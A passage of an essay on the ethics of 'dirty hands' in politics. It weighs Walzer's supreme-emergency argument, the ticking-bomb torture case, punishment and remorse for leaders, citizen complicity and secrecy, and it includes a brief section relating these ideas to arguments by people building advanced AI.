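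Coady also accuses Walzer of favouring states. When terrorists say they have no alternative, Walzer calls it a pretence, but he doesn't treat governments with the same suspicion. He has since conceded that terrorism might be justifiable in a supreme emergency, though only in response to genocidal oppression. In 2006, he wrote that attacks by Jewish militants on German civilians in the 1940s would have been excusable, though not justifiable, if they had been likely to stop the mass murder of the Jews. He set a stricter test for the militants than for Britain, although the threat to the Jews was far worse.

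In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron considers whether an enemy could also invoke the idea. If it is a moral principle, anyone whose community faces destruction should be able to invoke it. The German government could have said in early 1945 that its political community was about to end. Walzer would presumably answer that the Allies threatened a regime and not a people, but his opponents need not accept that description.

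Walzer sometimes appeals instead to the leader's job. He says no government can put the life of the community at risk while it can take any action, even an immoral one, that would reduce the danger. He adds, "That is what political leaders are for." Coady answers that a role has moral authority only because morality in general supports it. A Mafia hit man's duties to his bosses, for example, are not moral duties.

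Even genuine professional duties give way in an emergency. In the Tarasoff case, a counsellor at the University of California, Berkeley, learned that his client planned to kill a former girlfriend. He broke confidence to tell the police, who took little action, and the client killed her. A court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family. His role required secrecy, but general morality overrode that duty because a life was at stake. Walzer, by contrast, needs the duties of a role to override the general prohibition on killing the innocent.

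This objection does not rule out dirty hands entirely. A leader can argue that protecting people from massacre is a general moral duty, and that his office only makes him the one who must carry it out. But that duty is owed to foreigners as well as citizens, so it gives him much less reason to put his own community's survival ahead of other people's lives.

### The leader who inherits an unjust war

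Suppose a new leader inherits an unjust war and wants to end it. If she orders every soldier home tomorrow, the enemy may kill the people who depended on them, and her opponents at home may reverse the decision. She may reasonably conclude that she should keep fighting for some months while she arranges a politically workable withdrawal that protects innocent people. Coady calls this extrication. Her soldiers go on killing in an unjust cause, but as part of the best available way to stop. She can make this argument even if her country is in no danger.

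Walzer's politician in the colonial capital is in much the same position, although Walzer does not describe him that way. The politician inherited the colonial war that led the rebels to plant the bombs.

The risk is that a leader will keep finding reasons to continue. Coady observes that stories about dirty hands usually treat the leader's circumstances as fixed, when politicians can often change them. He thinks that anyone who pleads necessity must therefore work to change the circumstances that created it. A leader who gets her country out of an unjust war might go on to change the colonial policies that fed it, remove belligerent officials from the defence establishment and rethink the alliances that helped cause it. If she makes no such effort, her plea of necessity "should ring hollow." Walzer's politician does fairly well by this test, because he went straight to the capital to open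 peace talks. He would do badly if he ordered the torture and then carried on the war as before.

Coady is more doubtful about people who join a wrong to moderate it. The philosopher Victor Tadros has defended taking part in a war one knows to be unjust to make the fighting more restrained. Coady replies that one recruit in an authoritarian organisation could hardly have enough influence to make up for the violations he would have to commit or condone. He would regularly be pressed to kill soldiers he has no right to harm, and perhaps civilians too. Coady is more sympathetic to conscripts who try to limit the damage, since they did not choose to take part.

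### The ticking bomb

Henry Shue, one of the best-known opponents of torture, allowed an exception for extreme cases in a 1978 article, though he warned even then that "artificial cases make bad ethics." After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some intellectuals readily accepted torture in emergencies that were often far from supreme. In 2006, as Coady recounts, Shue criticised his earlier concession and called this sort of thinking "dreamland." He now opposes torture in practice without exception.

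In the usual story, it is certain that the captors have the right man, that he knows where the bomb is, and that torture will make him tell them in time. Real interrogators cannot be sure of any of this, and in Walzer's example the leader's prisoner only probably knows where the bombs are.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose the bombs will kill 300 people, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the prisoner knows where they are. If he knows, there is a 40 per cent chance that he will tell the truth under torture. If he tells the truth, there is a 50 per cent chance that he does so early enough for the police to clear the buildings.

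| What has to be true (all figures invented) | Chance, given the rows above | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| The story as usually told | 100% | 300 |
| The prisoner knows | 60% | 180 |
| He tells the truth | 40% | 72 |
| He speaks in time | 50% | 36 |

The chance that the torture works is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12 per cent, so the expected number of lives saved is 36 instead of 300. Even if each of the three chances were 90 per cent, the expected number would be only about 219. The calculation also leaves out people the police might have saved anyway, and time they might lose following false answers. There is a 40 per cent chance that the interrogators are torturing a man who has nothing to tell them.

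Thirty-six lives are still many, and a utilitarian could accept these figures and order the torture. But the leader would be certain to commit a crime and would have only a roughly one-in-eight chance of preventing the deaths from the explosion, much worse odds than the story suggests. A utilitarian would also have to count the wider effects of letting officials torture. The philosopher Bob Brecher, arguing purely from consequences, concludes that the ban on torture should be absolute.

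Coady adds that absolute rules are not peculiar. Utilitarians allow no exceptions to their own rule that one should bring about the best consequences, and we plausibly have better grounds for believing that torture is always wrong than for believing the utilitarian rule.

Walzer respects absolutism but thinks that, when disaster comes, it amounts to "a refusal to think about what it means for the heavens to fall." This is a fair complaint against anyone who would keep a rule whatever happened, without considering who would suffer. It does not apply to Shue, who thinks philosophers have imagined a catastrophe in which torture reliably succeeds and have thought too little about real ones. One can agree with Walzer that some conceivable disaster would justify breaking any rule, and with Shue that governments should never torture in practice.

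### Ends and means in AI development

People who build advanced AI also argue with their critics about ends and means. The builders usually argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so cautious people should be among those who build it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a careful version of this argument when he joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, although he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at ten per cent or more. He thought the only viable justification for developing superintelligence was that somebody else might do it otherwise, and he expected Anthropic to do more good than harm.

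Carlsmith does not mention dirty hands, and strictly his is not a dirty-hands argument, because he does not admit that joining a company that does this work is wrong, even though he says a wiser world would let no company do it. He also does not show that joining is necessary. Even if rivals continue, another developer may not make the outcome any safer, and Coady's doubt about the recruit who hopes to restrain an unjust war applies here too. Carlsmith does better on Coady's demand to change the circumstances, because he supports coordinated, enforceable limits on developing superintelligence.

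As for authority, Carlsmith himself thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, written after he resigned from OpenAI, would require anyone taking such risks to seek the broadest legitimate authority available, involve people without a conflict of interest, and have overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He also wants developers to write down when they would stop racing. His principles do not mention dirty hands either, but they show how much AI developers differ from Walzer's politician. The politician's office makes him responsible for the people in the apartment buildings, and nobody has given AI developers a comparable office.

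Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Anyone who reasoned that way would be even further from dirty hands, since a utilitarian who thinks a gamble is worth taking sees no wrong in it.

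## What do the wrongdoer and the citizens owe afterwards?

Even if the danger was grave enough and the leader had the authority to act, Walzer thinks the leader has committed a crime, so someone has to decide what his penalty should be. Walzer compares three traditional answers, which he loosely calls neoclassical, Protestant and Catholic. He finds each partly right but doubts he can combine them.

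### Glory, suffering or death

Machiavelli's ruler faces no penalty if he succeeds. Machiavelli writes that "when the act accuses, the result excuses," which Walzer takes to mean only that people come to think the result was worth the crime, or forget the crime while they praise the success. If the ruler fails, he gets no credit for good intentions. Machiavelli never says what the successful ruler thinks of himself afterwards. Walzer guesses that he basks in his glory, but then it is hard to explain why he was reluctant to learn how not to be good.

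Weber's politician answers for his wrongdoing by suffering. He follows the ethic of responsibility, which in politics means being willing to use violence. He also wants to save his soul, but Weber thinks the two aims can become irreconcilable. The politician chooses politics, knowing he may lose his soul, and suffers for the rest of his life.

Walzer wants politicians to have an inner life something like this, but he distrusts a man who sends others to their deaths and then says that nobody can know how much he suffers for it. Such a man decides for himself how much he should suffer, and people reasonably suspect him of hypocrisy or masochism. Walzer thinks the suffering sometimes needs public expression, which confirms that the act was wrong, and a public limit, because "we don't want to be ruled by men who have lost their souls." A leader who believes he is already damned has one less reason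 to avoid the next crime.

The third answer comes from *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about Russian revolutionaries who assassinate a grand duke. They accept that they are criminals and are prepared to die for it. Their execution atones for the killing, and they die happy. Walzer thinks Camus exaggerates a sensible doctrine. To explain the doctrine, Walzer compares the assassins with people who practise civil disobedience. Both break a rule because they believe they should, and both take responsibility by accepting the punishment.

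A penalty of this kind ends. Walzer mentions that Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps abstain from communion for three years. Walzer likewise thinks that a politician with dirty hands has committed a "determinate crime" and owes a determinate penalty. Once he has served it, his hands are clean again, or as clean as human hands can be.

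Walzer prefers Camus's view mainly because anyone who has to set a penalty must look closely at the crime. Only prudence restrains Machiavelli's ruler, and only his capacity for suffering restrains Weber's politician. Politicians also commit crimes they merely think are necessary, and a severe penalty gives them a reason not to do so too quickly or too often. But a willingness to accept the penalty shows only that someone is sincere, since a fanatic who has killed for no good reason may go to the scaffold just as willingly.

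Walzer admits that the comparison with civil disobedience also fails in an important way, because the state punishes people who break the law for moral reasons, but usually nobody punishes officials who break moral rules for reasons of state. "There is rarely a Czarist executioner waiting in the wings," he writes, and the only authority he can think of to punish them is a priest hearing confession. That leaves citizens to uphold the rules through argument and political activity, for instance by denying power and glory to the greatest liars.

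### Should anyone punish him?

Even if a suitable court existed, it would need a reason to punish someone who had done what he ought to do. Stephen de Wijze (2012), in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’*, agrees with Walzer that punishment is appropriate but argues that none of the usual theories of punishment can justify it. One theory justifies punishment as a way to change future behaviour, but we would want the leader to do the same thing if the same emergency arose again. Another justifies it as what wrongdoers deserve, but this leader acted rightly and for moral reasons. A third justifies it as a way to express condemnation, but we also want to honour him. De Wijze notes that Walzer draws on all three without explaining how they apply to such an unusual case.

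De Wijze dismisses deterrence too quickly. Walzer wants the penalty to discourage leaders who act hastily, and it could do that without discouraging those who are right to act. A leader who expected to go to prison might not order torture on a hunch, but might still order it if he were sure that hundreds of lives depended on it. But deterrence would be imperfect. The leader most willing to go to prison may be the most fervent rather than the best informed, and a selfish leader might let the bombs go off to protect himself.

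The philosopher Neil Levy accepts that people can get dirty hands but thinks it would be wrong to punish them. As de Wijze explains it, Levy holds that a person deserves blame only if he could have avoided doing wrong. A leader with dirty hands could not, so in Levy's view he is blameless even though he did wrong. Levy wants society to acknowledge what happened and compensate the victim instead of punishing the leader.

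Whether Levy is right that the leader could not have avoided blame depends partly on whether refusing would have kept his hands clean. If Walzer is right that it would, the leader could have avoided blame by refusing. But Walzer can hardly fault him for not refusing, since he thinks the leader ought to have given the order. If Nick is right that the leader gets his hands dirty either way, Levy's argument is stronger.

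Meisels (2007), in *Torture and the Problem of Dirty Hands*, makes a simpler objection to punishing an official. If he acted in good faith, with the utmost caution, and did what we would have wanted him to do, then punishing him is "simply wrong," much like punishing the innocent. Meisels does not think the torture was justified. She wants the law to ban torture absolutely but let judges excuse an official afterwards if he faced a genuine catastrophe and had no alternative. She rejects the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's proposal that judges issue torture warrants, because a warrant would permit the act in advance.

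Meisels's scheme relies on the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's distinction between rules for how the public should behave and rules for how judges should decide cases. Ideally, interrogators would hear only that torture is forbidden. Meisels admits that in reality they will also hear that courts may excuse it, so she wants courts to do so very rarely. This would achieve much of what Walzer wants from punishment, because the official would risk prison and have to explain himself. But for the risk to be real, courts would have to convict some officials who sincerely but wrongly thought they faced a catastrophe.

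De Wijze replies to Levy that a person may deserve no blame and still need punishment. He offers three grounds, which he calls catharsis, recognition of evil suffered, and causal responsibility. The first develops Walzer's remarks about penance. De Wijze borrows from Stephen Garvey, who argues that ordinary wrongdoers can atone through repentance, apology, reparation and penance, after which the victim may forgive them and the community can take them back. De Wijze thinks that a leader who did wrong in office needs to go through a similar process in public, under the appropriate authorities.

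Catharsis may be a good reason for a guilty leader to accept a penalty, but it is a weaker reason for the state to impose one. Punishment will not cleanse a leader who feels no guilt, and one who feels guilty could do penance voluntarily. The victims may also be unable to forgive because they are dead, as they were in the bombed German cities.

Walzer says that citizens can't punish the leader without getting their own hands dirty, and that they must then find a way to accept a penalty too. Coady objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if punishing someone who acted rightly is a justified wrong, then whoever punishes the citizens will also have dirty hands and must be penalized in turn, without end.

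The philosopher Cristina Roadevin would replace punishment with what she calls "no-fault forgiveness," which expresses disapproval of the act while recognising the good the leader did. The political theorist Peter Digeser worries that forgiveness would make it too easy for politicians to pass off immoral acts as necessary, and he recommends a lasting suspicion of government instead. Even if forgiveness is appropriate, only the prisoner can forgive the leader for the torture, though the people in the apartment buildings can thank him for saving them.

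### What should the leader feel?

De Wijze thinks philosophers lacked a name for what a good person feels after getting dirty hands, and he proposes "tragic-remorse." Ordinary regret is too weak, because anyone who reads about the torture in a newspaper can regret it. Bernard Williams described a stronger feeling, agent-regret. A driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels something a bystander does not, because he caused the death. But the leader, unlike the driver, did something wrong when he chose to have a man tortured. De Wijze thinks remorse doesn't fit either, because it belongs to wrongs that had no justification.

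Someone who feels tragic-remorse recognises that he has seriously wronged a person and that other people's evil acts left him no better choice. The feeling should move him to explain himself to those affected and to repair what he can. Tragic-remorse seems to describe Walzer's leader better than plain guilt does, because someone who feels ordinary remorse typically wishes he had acted differently, while the leader might give the same order again.

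Demetris Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, denies that good politicians have to suffer for getting their hands dirty. He calls the usual view, that they do, the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis. He thinks that if politics constantly requires dirty hands, politicians who suffer each time will either grow numb or leave. Tillyris mentions Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying that he was torn between his Christian faith and his political role.

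Tillyris thinks politics is a way of life with its own virtues, and that people who choose it give up moral innocence for good, whatever penance they do. They need experience instead, which the philosopher Stuart Hampshire connected with "guilty knowledge," the expectation that one will often have to choose the lesser of two evils and achieve only half of what one wanted. A politician can have this knowledge without feeling guilty. Tillyris's examples are Hoederer, the party leader in Sartre's play, who is calm about the filth on his hands, and Churchill, who wrote of the "inward excitement" of weighing terrible things against each other.

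Tillyris argues that anyone who suspects both men of hiding their pain is assuming that inner conflict must hurt because it is a kind of malfunction. He traces this assumption to Plato, who thought a healthy soul was harmonious, and contrasts it with Heraclitus's view that conflict is a normal part of life and even a source of vitality. He concedes that no evidence could settle which picture of the soul is true. So his argument makes the calm politician believable but does not show that we should want to be ruled by one.

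Churchill is an awkward example for Tillyris, because he wanted more bombing of German cities just when, on Walzer's account, the reason for it had lapsed. His calm may not have been the cause, but a leader untroubled by a crime has less reason to notice when it stops being necessary. Tillyris is closer to Walzer than he suggests, since he insists that a good politician acknowledges the moral harm he does. If a leader said publicly, even without anguish, that he had wronged the prisoner, and then accepted a penalty, Walzer would have most of what he wants.

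The rest of their disagreement depends on how often politicians get dirty hands. If only a threat to a community's survival can justify such acts, as Walzer came to believe, most leaders will never commit one, and a penance with a definite end makes sense. But if a politician had to commit such acts every month, penance could hardly restore his innocence each time.

### Do citizens share the guilt?

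Several philosophers argue that citizens get dirty hands too, since leaders act in their name. Martin Hollis reasons that officials in a legitimate state get their authority from the people, and concludes, "When their hands get dirty, so do ours." Dennis Thompson goes further, saying that democratic leaders act with our consent and on our principles. David Archard adds that, in a division of labour, citizens give some people the job of governing, which comes with moral permissions that other people lack.

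Coady answers that authorising someone to do a job does not authorise every means of doing it. Hiring a debt collector does not entitle him to torture the debtor, even if nothing else will recover the money. Leaders with dirty hands have also often broken the law, or the promises that got them elected. Walzer's politician, for example, denounced torture throughout his campaign, so it would be strange to say that people who voted for him partly for that reason had consented to torture.

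Thompson, quoted in de Wijze's *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*, recognises that consent creates a dilemma for democratic leaders. If citizens agree to the act, they share the leader's guilt. If they don't, he also wrongs them by bypassing the democratic process, and he casts doubt on whether the act was justified. David Shugarman concludes that dirty hands in a democracy are as impossible as a "free slave." He is thinking of Walzer's candidate, who makes a corrupt deal with a ward boss for votes. He has a point there, since such a deal damages the election that is supposed to give the winner his authority. The torture is a terrible wrong, but it doesn't damage democracy in that way.

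Much of this debate relies on claims about what "we" want. Walzer says that we want the candidate to make the deal, and Meisels that we would want the official to torture in a real catastrophe. These claims rest on the writers' intuitions, and Coady notes that Thompson offers neither an argument nor a survey to show that citizens consent. Tillyris mentions that opinion polls consistently find that people think politicians are liars, but those polls don't measure whether people want politicians to lie in a good cause. Even if most people did want that, this wouldn't show that the rest had agreed to it.

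Coady therefore holds only some citizens complicit. Suppose a leader tortures an innocent child to make the child's parent reveal where a bomb is. Coady thinks citizens share the leader's guilt if they believe the torture was deeply wrong but that he had to do it. He does not extend that guilt to citizens who believe the leader should have refused, or to those who believe the torture was right and not wrong at all. His view is persuasive for citizens who believe the leader should have refused, but not for those who saw nothing wrong with the torture. If it did wrong the child, they seem at least as implicated as people who supported it while believing it was wrong.

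Citizens who are not guilty may still have to help put things right. Coady reports de Wijze's view that all citizens of a democracy, including those who objected, should contribute to restitution for the victims, perhaps through higher taxes. Coady finds this plausible but thinks it does not depend on collective guilt. He distinguishes responsibility for a wrong from responsibility to repair it. Members of a political community can take pride in its good decisions and feel shame at its bad ones without having made either. A citizen who opposed the torture is not responsible for it, but her membership may give her a special responsibility to criticise it and help repair the damage. Similarly, someone who voted against a government loan still pays taxes to cover the interest.

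### May leaders keep it secret?

Citizens can only repair a wrong they know about. The political theorist Richard Bellamy (not the Bellamy who criticised supreme emergency) nevertheless argues that politicians with dirty hands should wear "clean gloves" and conceal what they did. Political conflict prevents any government from fully living up to the ideals of liberal democracy, but Bellamy thinks those ideals are worth preserving and fears that citizens will stop believing in them if leaders confess. Thompson objects that such leaders have "doubly dirty hands," because they have committed the original wrong and then prevented citizens from holding them to account.

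Bellamy may be right that a confession would damage public trust, although people would probably be angrier if they discovered the concealment themselves. The greater problem is that secrecy leaves the leader as the only judge of whether his crime was necessary. Secrecy also makes it much harder for the victim to get an apology or compensation.

Some justified deceptions have to stay secret for a time. A lie to hostage-takers, for example, is useless if the government announces it. The philosopher Sissela Bok accepts deception in a democracy only if the appropriate institutions have debated and approved the practice in advance, as they do when they allow police to deceive criminals to catch them. A government could combine this with a duty to disclose each case once the need for secrecy has passed. In Walzer's example, protecting the search for the bombs would justify secrecy for only about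 a day, because by then the police would have found the bombs or they would have gone off.
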